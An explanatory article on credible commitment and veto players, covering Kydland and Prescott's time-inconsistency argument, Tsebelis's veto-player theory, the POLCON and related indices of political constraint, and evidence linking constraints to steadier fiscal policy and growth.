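# Political constraints, credible commitment and the value of stable policy

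## What is the commitment problem, and how could a veto help?

A government has a commitment problem when nobody believes a promise that would benefit everyone, because the government will later gain by breaking it. A promise is credible when people have good reason to expect the government to keep it. A government reneges when it changes policy to take advantage of people who relied on the old one. Most constitutions contain veto points, stages at which somebody can block a change of policy, such as a second chamber, a president's signature, a coalition partner's consent or sometimes a popular vote. Veto points slow government down, which is why people mostly complain about them, but they also make it harder for a government to renege. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have asked how valuable that is. The same question now arises for a newer proposal, to let citizens veto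 policy that an AI system drafts.

### An investor's arithmetic

Suppose a company is thinking of building a plant that costs 100. The government promises a low tax on the plant's earnings. The company has to spend the money before it learns whether the promise will hold, and it cannot get the money back. The plant returns 150 to the company if the government keeps its word and 50 if the government raises the tax.

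The company thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the government will want to renege when the time comes. The expected return is then 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 = 90. That is less than the plant costs, so the company doesn't build it.

The government loses by this as well. If the plant would earn 170 in total, the promised tax would raise 20 and the higher tax 120. Once the plant is built, a finance minister could collect an extra 100 by charging the higher tax. But if the plant is never built, the government collects nothing.

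Suppose a second body can veto the tax rise and would independently agree to it half the time. The tax now goes up only if both the government and the second body want it, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The company's expected return rises to 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 = 120, so it builds. The government gains from losing some of its power, because its expected revenue rises from zero to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 50.

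If the second body always agrees with the government, the constitutional veto is worth nothing to the investor, because the probability of reneging goes back to 0.6 and the expected return to 90.

More generally, let *a* be the chance that the veto player consents when the government wants to renege. The expected return is 150 − 60*a*, which exceeds the cost of 100 as long as *a* is below five sixths. With these invented numbers, the veto player doesn't have to be especially sympathetic to investors, because refusing a little more than one time in six is enough. But *a* covers only the cases where the government wants to renege. A chamber that fights the government over schools, pensions and defence may still want to tax the plant whenever the government does, in which case *a* is 1.

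### Why good intentions do not solve it

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this problem can arise without greed or an upcoming election, so neither is needed to explain the 0.6. The government in their analysis still breaks its promises, even though it wants only the welfare of its citizens, knows how its actions affect the economy, and takes the whole future into account.

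A government may promise a policy for next year to persuade people to save or build this year. Once they have done so, the promise can no longer affect those decisions, and the best policy is usually a different one. People can see this coming, so they do not believe the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Kydland and Prescott's work later won them the Nobel memorial prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), explained it with a tax example. A government must raise a fixed sum from two taxes, one on income from capital and one on wages. People decide a period ahead how much capital to supply, but decide how much to work only in the period itself. If the government can bind itself in advance, it should choose the two rates so that

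θ/(1 − θ) × ε(K) = τ/(1 − τ) × ε(L)

where θ is the tax rate on capital, τ the rate on labour, and ε the elasticity of each, meaning how strongly its supply responds to what the tax leaves over. The less something responds, the more heavily the government should tax it. Capital does respond, given time, so the government announces a moderate rate. Then the period arrives. The capital is already in place and can no longer respond, so its elasticity is now zero. Shifting the burden from wages to capital discourages no saving that has not already happened, and it removes a discouragement to work. A kind government therefore raises the tax on capital. Savers foresee this, save less, and everyone ends up poorer.

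The Academy points out that the result in this example does not come from a conflict between the government and its citizens, or from unforeseen events. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, whereas complaints about a greedy despot would be expected.

The algebra in Kydland and Prescott's two-period case makes the gap exact. Let S be social welfare, π₂ the policy of the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second periods; X₁ and X₂ are the functions that give those decisions. A government choosing in the second period sets

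∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, sets a longer sum to zero. It contains one more term:

∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁].

This term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today, multiplied by the value of that behaviour to society. Tomorrow's government leaves the term out because people have already acted by then. The two choices are the same only if the term is zero, either because expectations do not change behaviour or because the behaviour does not matter to society.

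Kydland and Prescott also gave more everyday examples. It may be best that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, the government will put up dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build. Similarly, once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but if the government always did that, there would soon be few new inventions. The example closest to the plant comes from the oil markets of the 1970s. Some people wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. They argued, correctly, that the tax could not affect decisions the companies had already made, but it could well affect later ones.

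They proposed taking discretion away from policymakers, though not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". They wanted simple rules that are slow to change, and suggested that Congress might legislate fiscal and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. They also noted that a majority, such as the workers, could rationally choose a constitution that stops it from expropriating capitalists, because more saving would raise wages. This is the same kind of gain as the treasury's 50 in the plant example.

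None of this yet makes the case for a veto, and the pure version of the theory makes that case harder. If reneging is best for everyone once the capital is in place, a second chamber that has the same goal as the government and votes at the same moment will also choose to renege, so its *a* is 1. To be useful, the veto player has to want something different from the government at the moment of temptation. It might represent the owners of the plant, or expect to need the country's good name later. Ganghof (2003) describes the basic idea behind all veto player theories as simple, namely that an actor with veto power will use it against policies that go against her own interests. She will therefore stop the government from breaking a promise only when breaking it goes against those interests.

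### What a veto player can and cannot do

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard account of how vetoes work. Tsebelis (1995), *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body who must agree before a policy can change. Some veto players are created by a constitution, like the House, the Senate and the president in the United States. Others are parties whose votes a governing coalition needs. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if the veto players fail to agree, and a proposal can replace it only if every veto player prefers the proposal. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that they all prefer the winset of the status quo.

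In the plant example, the tax rate is 20 per cent and the government wants 40. It prefers rates closer to 40, so it would accept anything between 20 and 60, but acting alone it would choose 40. If a chamber that wants 25 can veto changes, the tax can rise only to a rate between 20 and 30, because the chamber rejects all others. If a third body that wants 15 also has a veto, no change can pass, because the other two reject every rate it prefers to 20.

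Suppose instead that the third body would like 35. It accepts anything from 20 to 50, which includes everything the government and the chamber can agree on, so its veto changes nothing. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) calls this the absorption rule: a player whose position lies among those of the existing players adds no constraint. In general, however many issues are decided at once, an additional veto player can shrink the set of possible changes or leave it as it was, but can never enlarge it. The distance between players matters as well as their number. If the chamber's favourite rate were 22 instead of 25, the possible changes would run only from 20 to 24.

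A French example shows how a veto can block measures and how a majority can get around it. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament, the majority tried to legislate by government ordinance, and Mitterrand refused to sign. The majority then passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto. Tsebelis notes that the need for the president's signature would have made no difference if the president had been from the majority's own side.

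In Tsebelis (2002), *Veto Players*, many veto players with differing aims produce stable policy, while a single one may produce unstable policy but does not have to. A lone ruler who never wants to raise the tax never raises it, but the company has to guess whether the ruler will ever want to.

A further limit is that a veto protects whatever happens when nobody agrees on anything, which may not be the current policy. If the low tax is permanent law, a veto protects it, but if the law expires in five years unless parliament renews it, a veto player can end the low tax by blocking renewal. More vetoes also make it harder to keep a promise to do something new, such as building the road to the plant.

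### Deciding, and sticking to a decision

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins distinguish two abilities that a state needs, decisiveness (the ability to make a decision) and resoluteness (the ability to stick to it). In *Political Structure and Economic Policy* (2000), they count the inability to decide and the inability to pursue a consistent policy among the main ways in which democracies fail. Fixing one of these failures tends to cause the other. As Haggard and McCubbins summarise the argument in *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy*, more effective vetoes make it harder to change policy and easier to commit to it.

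The effective number of vetoes depends on whether the bodies holding them have different goals, as well as on how many bodies there are. Haggard and McCubbins call the first separation of purpose and the second separation of powers. Where several bodies hold vetoes but all pursue the same goal, perhaps because one party runs them all, the effective number may be close to one. Haggard and McCubbins placed the Mexico and Taiwan of their day in that class. Madison argued in 1788 that a second chamber guards against "sinister combinations" in proportion to how much it differs from the first. For the same reason, Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, built his index of political constraints, POLCON, from preferences as well as from the number of branches with a veto.

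Some researchers question whether a state must become less adaptable to make credible commitments. In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) compared how stable countries' policies were and how well they adapted to shocks, controlling for income, region and legal tradition. They did not find that countries with more stable policies adapted worse, and they judged Chile's policies to be both more credible and more adaptable than Argentina's. Their explanation is that politicians who expect to deal with each other again can keep a bargain and still agree to adjust it when circumstances change. This is a good reason not to infer a country's record from its constitution alone. The trade-off may still exist, however, because a well-run country may do better on both measures and another veto might still slow its response to shocks.

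The standard objection is that vetoes preserve bad policies as much as good ones. A tax that ruins investors is as hard to repeal as one that attracts them. Tsebelis agrees, and argues that many veto players will keep deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland. Tsebelis takes no general position on whether stability is desirable, because that depends on what one thinks of the existing policy. Vetoes may also affect which policies governments choose in the first place. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, model a legislature with several veto players and find that inefficient policies are easier to repeal than efficient ones, which helps explain why rational politicians might choose a quota where a tax would achieve the same end at lower cost. The objection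 shows that more vetoes are not always better. The plant example still holds, because both the company and the treasury want to keep the policy in question, but any harm from rigidity must be subtracted from what they gain.

### Citizen vetoes and popular initiatives

Voters can also hold a veto. A citizen veto is a popular vote that can stop a proposed policy from taking effect. A popular initiative lets citizens propose and vote on a new law or the repeal of an old one. The two have nearly opposite effects on the credibility of a promise, even though both put a question to the same voters and people often group them together as direct democracy.

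A citizen veto adds a veto player, because voters must let a change through after the legislature approves it. By Tsebelis's result, the set of possible changes therefore cannot grow. In the plant example, the government and the second body together renege with probability 0.3. If voters would independently approve the reversal half the time, that probability falls to 0.15, and the company's expected return rises from 120 to 135.

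An initiative provides a second way to make the same change. Tsebelis describes referendums as an alternative way of legislating in which the popular decision overrides the ordinary one. If the typical voter would like a tax of 35 per cent, an initiative could pass any rate between 20 and 50, including all the rates above 30 that the chamber would have blocked. If there is a 0.3 probability that voters impose the higher tax, independent of the 0.3 probability that the government and the second body do so, the low tax survives with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The investor's expected return drops to 99, so the company does not invest.

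The initiative addresses the objection about bad policies because it lets citizens bypass the people defending a bad law. But it can also be used to overturn the law that contains the investor's tax promise. Much depends on who can put a question to voters. Tsebelis expects that where groups may pay people to collect signatures, the questions will come from rich groups whose preferences are far from current policy, and that the law may swing from one extreme to the other.

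A president who can call a popular vote without the legislature's consent can bypass the legislature's veto. Voters can then only accept or reject what the president proposes, though they do sometimes reject it, as French voters did with de Gaulle's proposal in 1969. Such a vote is a citizen veto only where the ordinary legislative approvals are still required. Even then, it protects the company only if voters sometimes oppose the government over the plant's tax, and they may have little reason to do so if someone else owns the plant.

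## How do researchers measure how constrained a government is?

An investor in the plant example would like to know *a*, the chance that a veto player consents when the government wants to renege. Nobody can observe that for every country and year, so researchers testing the theory use substitutes. The best known are POLCON, which Henisz derives from a simple model of political bargaining; a count of checks and balances that World Bank economists began compiling; and a seven-point scale from the Polity project, whose coders judge how far other groups limit a country's chief executive. All three measure how constrained a government is in general, not the chance that it will break a particular promise.

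### From a line to a score

Henisz (2015), in *POLCON_2005 Codebook*, sets out the method. Imagine every possible policy as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The status quo lies somewhere on the line, and so does the favourite policy of each political actor. Every actor has a veto, and accepts only changes that bring policy closer to its own favourite. Henisz then assumes that all these points fall on the line at random, independently of each other. Policy can move only within the range that every actor prefers to the status quo. The wider that range, the less an investor can rely on present policy, so

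constraint = 1 − width of the range.

Henisz treats an executive, one legislative chamber and the status quo as three random points on a line. On average, three such points divide the line into four equal parts, so he places them at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and works through their six possible orders.

| Order from left to right | Changes both accept | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Executive, status quo, chamber | None | 1 |
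| Chamber, status quo, executive | None | 1 |
| Status quo, executive, chamber | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Status quo, chamber, executive | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Executive, chamber, status quo | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Chamber, executive, status quo | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |

Nothing passes when the status quo lies between the two actors, because they want to move policy in opposite directions. They agree on the direction when the status quo lies at one end. In the third row, the executive's preferred policy is 1/2, so it accepts anything between 1/4 and 3/4. The chamber accepts everything above 1/4, so the range they share is 1/2 wide. Averaging the six orders gives (1 + 1 + 4 × 1/2)/6 = 2/3.

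Three independent actors and the status quo make four points, at 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. In either of the middle positions the status quo is safe and the score is 1. At either end, the nearest actor accepts a range 2/5 wide, the others accept all of it too, and the score is 3/5. The average is (1 + 1 + 3/5 + 3/5)/4 = 4/5. For *n* actors, the same reasoning gives

1 − 4/[(n + 1)(n + 2)],

which yields Henisz's values of 13/15 for four actors and 19/21 for five. Each extra veto adds less than the one before.

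The formula would give a lone executive 1/3, because even a dictator doesn't want to move policy away from their own preference. Henisz sets this case to 0 instead, reasoning that an unchecked executive can always get the policy it prefers and the next executive may want something quite different. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the first veto appear twice as valuable, since adding it now raises the score by 2/3 instead of 1/3.

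### Adjusting for parties

A chamber run by the executive's own party may not be much of a check, so Henisz adjusts the score using fractionalization, the probability that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. If the executive's party leads the chamber, or belongs to the coalition that does, Henisz multiplies the one-chamber score of 2/3 by the fractionalization. An aligned chamber with a fractionalization of 1/4 scores 1/6, and one with 3/4 scores 1/2, since a leader with a fragile coalition has more people to satisfy. If the opposition controls the chamber, the multiplier is one minus the fractionalization, so a united opposition (1/4) scores 1/2 and a splintered one (3/4) scores 1/6. For two chambers, Henisz averages the two multipliers and multiplies the two-chamber score of 4/5 by the result.

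Guyana is an example of this adjustment. In 1990 the president's party held 42 of the 53 seats, which gave a fractionalization of 0.35 and a POLCON score of 0.24. After the next election another party held the presidency with a smaller majority, and Henisz raised the score to 0.37, although the number of veto points was the same.

The formula's treatment of opposition-led chambers is harder to defend. In Bolivia in 1990, the opposition led both chambers, each with a fractionalization of 0.74, and the country scored only 0.21. If the president's party had led them, the score would have been 0.59. The formula thus implies that a president gains freedom by losing control of a fragmented congress. Henisz reasons that a divided opposition struggles to unite against a policy, but a divided chamber may also struggle to assemble the majority needed to pass a bill.

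Measures of constraint are limited partly by the available data. Henisz and Zelner, in *Measures of Political Risk*, concede that they had no separate figures for how divided the majority and the opposition each were, so they used a figure for the whole legislature as an imperfect proxy. Beck, Clarke and colleagues (2001), in *New Tools in Comparative Political Economy*, calculated the two separately and found a correlation of only 0.27 between them. They warned that a single figure for the whole legislature is likely to mislead for many purposes.

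### Courts and provinces

The measure described so far, POLCON III, covers the executive and up to two legislative chambers. POLCON V adds an independent judiciary and sub-federal units, such as states or provinces. Henisz counts these units only if they put substantive limits on national fiscal policy, and found just 13 countries where they had done so at some time since 1960.

A country's score can depend heavily on whether the measure counts its courts. In 1990, New Zealand had a single chamber, controlled by the government, with a fractionalization of 0.49. POLCON III's formula gives it a score of 0.49 × 2/3 = 0.33. When Henisz added the court as a fully independent actor, the score rose to 0.73. For 44 countries, Henisz also collected the appointment history of the highest court to see whether the governing party had chosen the judges. Accounting for this lowered New Zealand's score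 to 0.40. Henisz and Zelner doubt that a court can stay independent where the legislature is not, so they also question whether it should count as a separate veto point.

### Counting checks and judging executives

The World Bank measure is a count of veto players, though Beck and colleagues gave a country a score of one if its legislative elections were uncompetitive, regardless of its constitution. *DPI2023 Database of Political Institutions* (Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules. They add one for a chief executive, one if that executive won a competitive election and one if the opposition controls the legislature. In a presidential system, each chamber adds one more, unless the president's party has a lower-house majority and voters choose between closed party lists, which give party leaders a strong hold on their legislators. In a parliamentary system, each coalition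 party that the government needs for its majority adds one. A governing party adds another if its economic position is closer to the opposition's than to that of the chief executive's party.

Henisz and Zelner object that the tenth check adds as much to the checks count as the second, whereas in Tsebelis's theory each additional player matters less than the last. Researchers could take the logarithm of the count, but that curve would be arbitrary, while POLCON's follows from a model. This is an advantage only if the model is sound. The checks count uses the recorded positions of actual parties, though it sorts them only into left, right and centre.

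Polity's coders rate how limited an executive's power is in practice, on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 means the executive has unlimited authority and, for example, repeatedly rules by decree. A 3 means slight to moderate limits, a 5 means substantial limits, and a 7 means other groups have at least as much power as the executive. The even numbers are for cases in between. A legislature that often defeats the executive's proposals is evidence for a 5. The limits may also come from a ruling party, a council of nobles or the military, which POLCON does not count.

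Most parliamentary systems qualify for a 7, because parliament chooses the government and can remove it. New Zealand scores 0.33 under POLCON III, however, because a parliament led by the governing party rarely wants to use that power.

### How well the measures agree

Henisz reports a correlation of 0.71 between POLCON and Polity's executive constraints, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some of this agreement comes from shared inputs, because Henisz used Polity's data to decide which countries had effective legislatures and, together with a commercial rating of law and order, which had independent courts.

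Henisz found that the agreement breaks down in South and East Asia, and gave these scores for 1994:

| | Polity (1 to 7) | POLCON (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 | 0.41 |
| Thailand | 4 | 0.34 |
| Malaysia | 7 | 0.13 |
| Indonesia | 2 | 0.00 |
| Average of all countries | 4.8 | 0.35 |

These figures conflict less with Polity than Henisz suggests. Both measures put South Korea above the average and Indonesia far below it. They differ sharply only on Malaysia, whose 0.13 appears to come from the version of Henisz's index that uses judges' appointments. In Henisz's country table, Malaysia averages 0.71 on the ordinary index for 1990–94 and 0.13 on the court-adjusted one. The disagreement over Malaysia is therefore largely about whether its judges were independent. Henisz's index conflicts more clearly with the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial rating of the risks investors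 face, which gave the four countries 7, 6, 6 and 6 out of 7.

Henisz took the financial crisis that soon hit the region as support for POLCON's low scores. Four countries in one crisis are weak evidence, and Singapore's score counts against the measure. When Henisz and Zelner criticise democracy scores as a guide for investors, they treat Singapore as an obviously better place to invest than Benin. Yet POLCON gives Singapore a lower average score than Benin for 1990–94, 0.05 compared with 0.13.

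The measures also react at different speeds. In Peru, the Philippines, South Africa and South Korea, POLCON changed in the year of the political transition, while Polity and the risk ratings changed up to five years later or not at all. Henisz considers this an advantage of POLCON, and it is one if new institutions constrain the government from the start. If presidents keep ignoring a new parliament for several years, the slower scores are more accurate.

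### Which data are current

Only the checks count is reasonably up to date. The Inter-American Development Bank now publishes it, and the edition described in Cruz (2026), *The Database of Political Institutions (DPI)*, covers about 180 countries from 1975 to 2023. Polity's current series covers 167 countries from 1800 to 2018. Its American funder, the Political Instability Task Force, withdrew support in early 2020, though a revised version was still in development, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*.

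The *Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset* from the QoG Institute, a Swedish institute that republishes political data, lists a 2017 release and a last update in January 2023. But the scores in its *Political Constraints Index V* stop in 2016, covering 183 countries from 1960 onward. POLCON III goes back to 1800 for some countries. Henisz relies on Polity to identify effective legislatures and courts, so anyone extending POLCON beyond 2018 would need another source for both.

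### What the scores leave out

POLCON assumes that preferences are random so that it can cover so many countries. In the plant example, a chamber that wants a tax of 15 per cent blocks every increase from 20, while a chamber that wants 40 allows any increase the government asks for. If the two chambers have the same party make-up, POLCON gives them the same score. Henisz calls the assumption "strong and unrealistic", and the party adjustment only partly corrects for it, because parties that disagree about most things may agree about taxing a foreign company.

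Henisz also leaves out who controls the agenda. In the earlier order, where the status quo is at 1/4, the executive at 1/2 and the chamber at 3/4, policy moves to 1/2 if the executive makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. It can move almost to 3/4, nearly twice as far, if the chamber makes the proposal. The constraint score is 1/2 in both cases. Henisz lists other omissions, including the political role of the army and the church, ethnic tensions and informal institutions generally.

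Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, raises deeper problems that affect the whole field. Researchers have to decide who the veto players are, find out what they want, and judge whether they count equally.

German tax policy shows how hard it is to identify veto players. German politicians and judges both accept that different kinds of income should be taxed equally. But politicians make exceptions to win votes and balance budgets, while the constitutional court has to consider what is legally defensible. As a result, the court became a crucial veto player on tax. A researcher who assumed that judges side with the parties that appointed them would have missed the court's role.

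Preferences are no easier to measure. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof attributes these cuts to a change in finance ministers' beliefs about the effects of high rates, which a party's score on a left-right scale would not have captured.

As for equal weight, the Australian Senate can veto any bill, and small parties and independents had held the deciding votes there for most of the period since 1962. Ganghof argues that they were more accommodating than a large opposition party would have been, because they had no hope of governing and feared a reputation for obstruction.

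Ganghof also points out that published indices include anything from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently. With so many indices, a researcher can probably find one that correlates with almost any outcome. This is less of a problem for POLCON than for most indices, because Henisz derived its formula from a model. But POLCON also has several versions, and they can give very different scores, such as 0.33, 0.40 and 0.73 for New Zealand. A finding about investment or policy volatility that appears under only one version deserves little confidence.

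### Do any of them count referendums?

Neither POLCON nor the checks count treats voters as a veto player. The codebook for the checks count mentions referendums in its guidance on judging how competitive elections are, but its counting rules do not add a check for them. Polity's list of groups that can limit an executive is open-ended, but its examples are legislatures, parties, nobles, soldiers and judges. Switzerland, which votes on national laws more than any other country, averaged 0.87 on POLCON in 1990–94, just above Belgium and the United States, and would have had the same score without referendums.

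Ganghof describes an older index that does count referendums, a seven-point scale of constitutional structures that Huber, Ragin and Stephens built in 1993 to study welfare states. It gives a point for referendums and up to two each for federalism and a strong second chamber. Ganghof finds no clear theoretical reason for those weights, and notes that they raise the scores of Switzerland and the United States, the two countries that best fit the argument Huber and colleagues were making. Adding a point would also not suit every kind of popular vote. A citizen veto could enter POLCON's formula as one more actor, but an initiative could not, because it is a second route to change.

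## Is policy steadier where governments are constrained?

If vetoes shrink the set of changes that can pass, policy should move less in countries with high constraint scores. In *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*, Henisz (2004) noted that much research assumed this but few people had tested it. Using two measures of checks and balances and nine types of fiscal policy, Henisz found that checks and balances reduce the volatility of both government spending and revenue. The comparison covered times of economic upheaval as well as calm. The distinction is useful because a government that changes policy in a crisis may only be responding to it, so investors have less reason to hold the change against it.

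### Separating decisions from circumstances

Policy volatility means the size and frequency of policy changes that economic conditions do not explain. To measure it, researchers have to estimate what a government would normally have done in the same conditions. Fatás and Mihov (2003), in *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion*, divide fiscal policy into automatic responses to the economy, deliberate responses to it, and deliberate changes made for other reasons. They wanted to isolate the last of these. For each of 91 countries, using at least 25 years of data from 1960 to 2000, they estimated

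ΔG = α + β × ΔY + γ × ΔG₋₁ + δ × W + ε

where ΔG is the growth of real government spending, ΔY the growth of GDP, ΔG₋₁ the previous year's spending growth, and W a time trend, inflation and the square of inflation. Whatever these do not explain ends up in ε. If the equation predicts that spending will grow by 2 per cent and it grows by 6, then ε is 4 points for that year. Fatás and Mihov define a country's policy volatility as the standard deviation of ε, which is roughly the size of a typical unexplained change.

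They used spending rather than the budget deficit because the deficit widens in a recession without anybody deciding that it should. Spending also affects GDP in the same year, so they estimated β only from the part of GDP growth that they could predict from oil prices and earlier growth, inflation and spending. For 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the result had a correlation of 0.93 with a measure based on the OECD's adjustments for the business cycle.

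Each country has its own β, so a government that sharply raises spending in every boom counts as steady. This is a reasonable way to measure steadiness when the question is credibility, because companies can plan around a predictable policy even if it is a very bad one.

### How much do constraints explain?

Fatás and Mihov then compared policy volatility with POLCON. On its own, POLCON explains 54 per cent of the variation in volatility between countries, which is a lot for a single political variable. The coefficient is −1.869. Because volatility is measured in logarithms, this means that a country scoring 0.1 higher on POLCON has about 17 per cent lower policy volatility.

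Other features of the political system add little. When Fatás and Mihov include the electoral system, the number of elections and whether the country has a president, the share explained rises only to 55 per cent and the POLCON coefficient shrinks to −1.377. Policy is about 50 per cent more volatile in countries with presidents than in parliamentary ones with the same POLCON score. Fatás and Mihov had expected this, because a president does not have to fear a vote of no confidence. Countries with more elections have steadier spending, but this does not hold among democracies alone.

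The regression behind the 54 per cent figure does not control for income. Rich countries tend to have more constrained governments and steadier budgets, perhaps for reasons unrelated to vetoes. Fatás and Mihov therefore split the sample at a GDP of $9,000 per person. With all four political variables included, the coefficient on POLCON is −2.205 in the 28 rich countries and −0.627 in the 60 poor ones. Together, the four variables explain 43 per cent of the variation among the rich countries and 18 per cent among the poor.

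Policy volatility was 3.9 per cent in Portugal and 2.6 per cent in Spain, a third lower. The headline coefficient implies that a country would need a POLCON score 0.22 higher to cut its volatility by a third. The coefficient for poor countries implies a score 0.65 higher, which is most of the scale. Adding constraints therefore seems to steady spending least in the countries where investors have the most to worry about.

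The result could also depend on which version of POLCON is used. Fatás and Mihov used POLCON V, the version that counts courts and provinces, and did not report the same test with POLCON III. New Zealand scores more than twice as high on one version as on the other.

### From steadier spending to faster growth

Fatás and Mihov argue that political institutions determine how freely a government changes its spending, that erratic spending makes the economy's output more volatile, and that volatile output slows growth.

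They estimate that cutting the volatility of spending policy by 1 per cent cuts output volatility by at least 0.8 per cent. They again use Portugal as an example. If it brought its policy volatility down to Spain's level, a fall of 33 per cent, its output volatility would fall by 26 per cent, from 2.65 to just under 2.

The 0.8 estimate comes from a method that uses political institutions to predict policy volatility, and so assumes that those institutions affect output only through government spending. A plain regression with the same control variables gives about 0.4, which would halve Portugal's gain. Fatás and Mihov attribute the difference to measurement error in the plain regression. It could also arise because constrained governments steady the economy in other ways, such as monetary policy. Fatás and Mihov tested for this by letting POLCON affect output directly. The estimated direct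 effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it was not small.

The evidence for the last step, from output volatility to growth, is weaker. Once Fatás and Mihov control for initial income and schooling, countries with more volatile output do not grow significantly more slowly. They find a clear effect only for the part of output volatility that policy volatility predicts. Each additional percentage point of that part is associated with about 0.8 percentage points less growth a year, a figure they concede may be an upper bound.

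The three steps look quite different in rich and poor countries:

| Fatás and Mihov's estimates | All countries | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in policy volatility if POLCON rises by 0.1 | 13% | 20% | 6% |
| Fall in output volatility if policy volatility falls by 10% | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| Gain in annual growth if policy-induced output volatility falls by one point | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |

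Constraints are associated with much steadier spending in rich countries and less so in poor ones, but steadier spending does more for the economy in poor countries. Multiplying the estimates for these two relationships implies that a 0.1 rise in POLCON adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in the whole sample, 0.3 in poor countries and 0.13 in rich ones. These figures have wide margins of error, but the effect is larger in the whole sample than in either half, which suggests that part of the result comes from comparing rich countries with poor ones.

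Portugal is in the rich group. Matching Spain would add a little over half a percentage point to its annual growth according to the estimates for all countries, but about 0.15 points according to the estimates for rich countries.

Ten years later, Fatás and Mihov returned to the question in *Policy Volatility, Institutions, and Economic Growth* (2013), using data from 93 countries. An increase of one standard deviation in policy volatility is associated with annual growth more than one percentage point lower when they compare countries with each other, and about 0.74 points lower in panel estimates, which also use changes over time. A country that loses 0.74 points a year for 30 years ends up about a fifth poorer than it would have been. They describe the effect as direct, so the case no longer depends on volatile output as an intermediate step. One obvious route is investment, since companies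 may put off building when they cannot predict policy.

### Is the budget the right place to look?

In *Institutional Causes, Macroeconomic Symptoms*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2002) agree that weak institutions make economies unstable, but doubt that macroeconomic policy is the main reason.

Acemoglu and colleagues studied former European colonies from 1970 to 1997. Because prosperity may produce good institutions as well as result from them, they needed something that had shaped institutions long ago and had no other effect on the modern economy. They used the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Where Europeans were likely to die of malaria or yellow fever, few settled, and the colonial powers tended to set up a state for extracting wealth. They argue that these states left weak institutions. The method fails if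 the same diseases also make economies volatile today. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this unlikely, because local adults had developed immunity to the diseases that killed the settlers.

The old death rates predict how constrained a country's executive was around 1950 to 1970, on Polity's seven-point scale. Countries where they predicted weaker constraints had more volatile growth and deeper slumps. Once Acemoglu and colleagues accounted for these constraints, inflation and the size of government added little to the explanation, though overvalued exchange rates may have added something.

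Ghana illustrates their argument. After independence, Kwame Nkrumah's government took money from cocoa farmers through a state marketing board and an overvalued currency, and passed it to supporters in the towns. Nkrumah also enlarged the president's powers through a fraudulent plebiscite. With so much to gain from holding office, rival groups fought over it, and Ghana had five coups between 1966 and 1982. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that without the overvalued currency, which many economists would blame for the instability, the politicians would have found another way to take the farmers' money. They call this a seesaw effect, in which rulers who cannot use one instrument use another.

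Fatás and Mihov replied directly to Acemoglu and colleagues in the working version of their later study, *Policy Volatility, Institutions and Economic Growth*. They confirmed that average inflation and average government spending stop mattering once institutions enter the regression. But averages don't measure how much a policy varies, and when they used volatility instead, the effect on growth remained. This is a good but limited answer. Acemoglu and colleagues had found exchange rate volatility less useful than their main measures, but they had not tested the volatility of spending.

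The seesaw effect is harder to answer and matters more for credibility. Parliament's tight control of the budget does little for a cocoa farmer if the president controls the marketing board.

Neither side isolates the effect of vetoes. Acemoglu and colleagues treat constraints on the executive as one sign of a cluster of institutions that includes the rule of law, secure property and broad access to education. Their evidence therefore cannot show that adding a second chamber to an otherwise unchanged country would make it more stable. They also mention that some former colonies had high constraint scores in 1970 because they had adopted the colonial power's constitution, though they had not really put it into practice. Vetoes that exist only on paper have no steadying effect, which may partly explain why POLCON predicts so little in poor countries.

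### Erratic spending and broken promises

Fatás and Mihov's measure of policy volatility counts only what governments spend on wages, goods and services. If the government in the plant example raises the tax and uses the extra 100 to repay debt, it breaks its promise to the company, but its policy volatility does not change. Its volatility would go up if it kept the promise and hired thousands of soldiers because a neighbour had mobilised, even though it would not have taken advantage of anyone.

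Some of the unexplained spending may even reflect a failure to act. Fatás and Mihov note that coalition governments can be slow to agree on a response to a shock. If a country usually cuts spending after such a shock but this time its parties cannot agree on how, the gap between expected and actual spending counts as volatility. A measure like this therefore partly mixes up governments that change policy too easily with those that cannot change it when they should.

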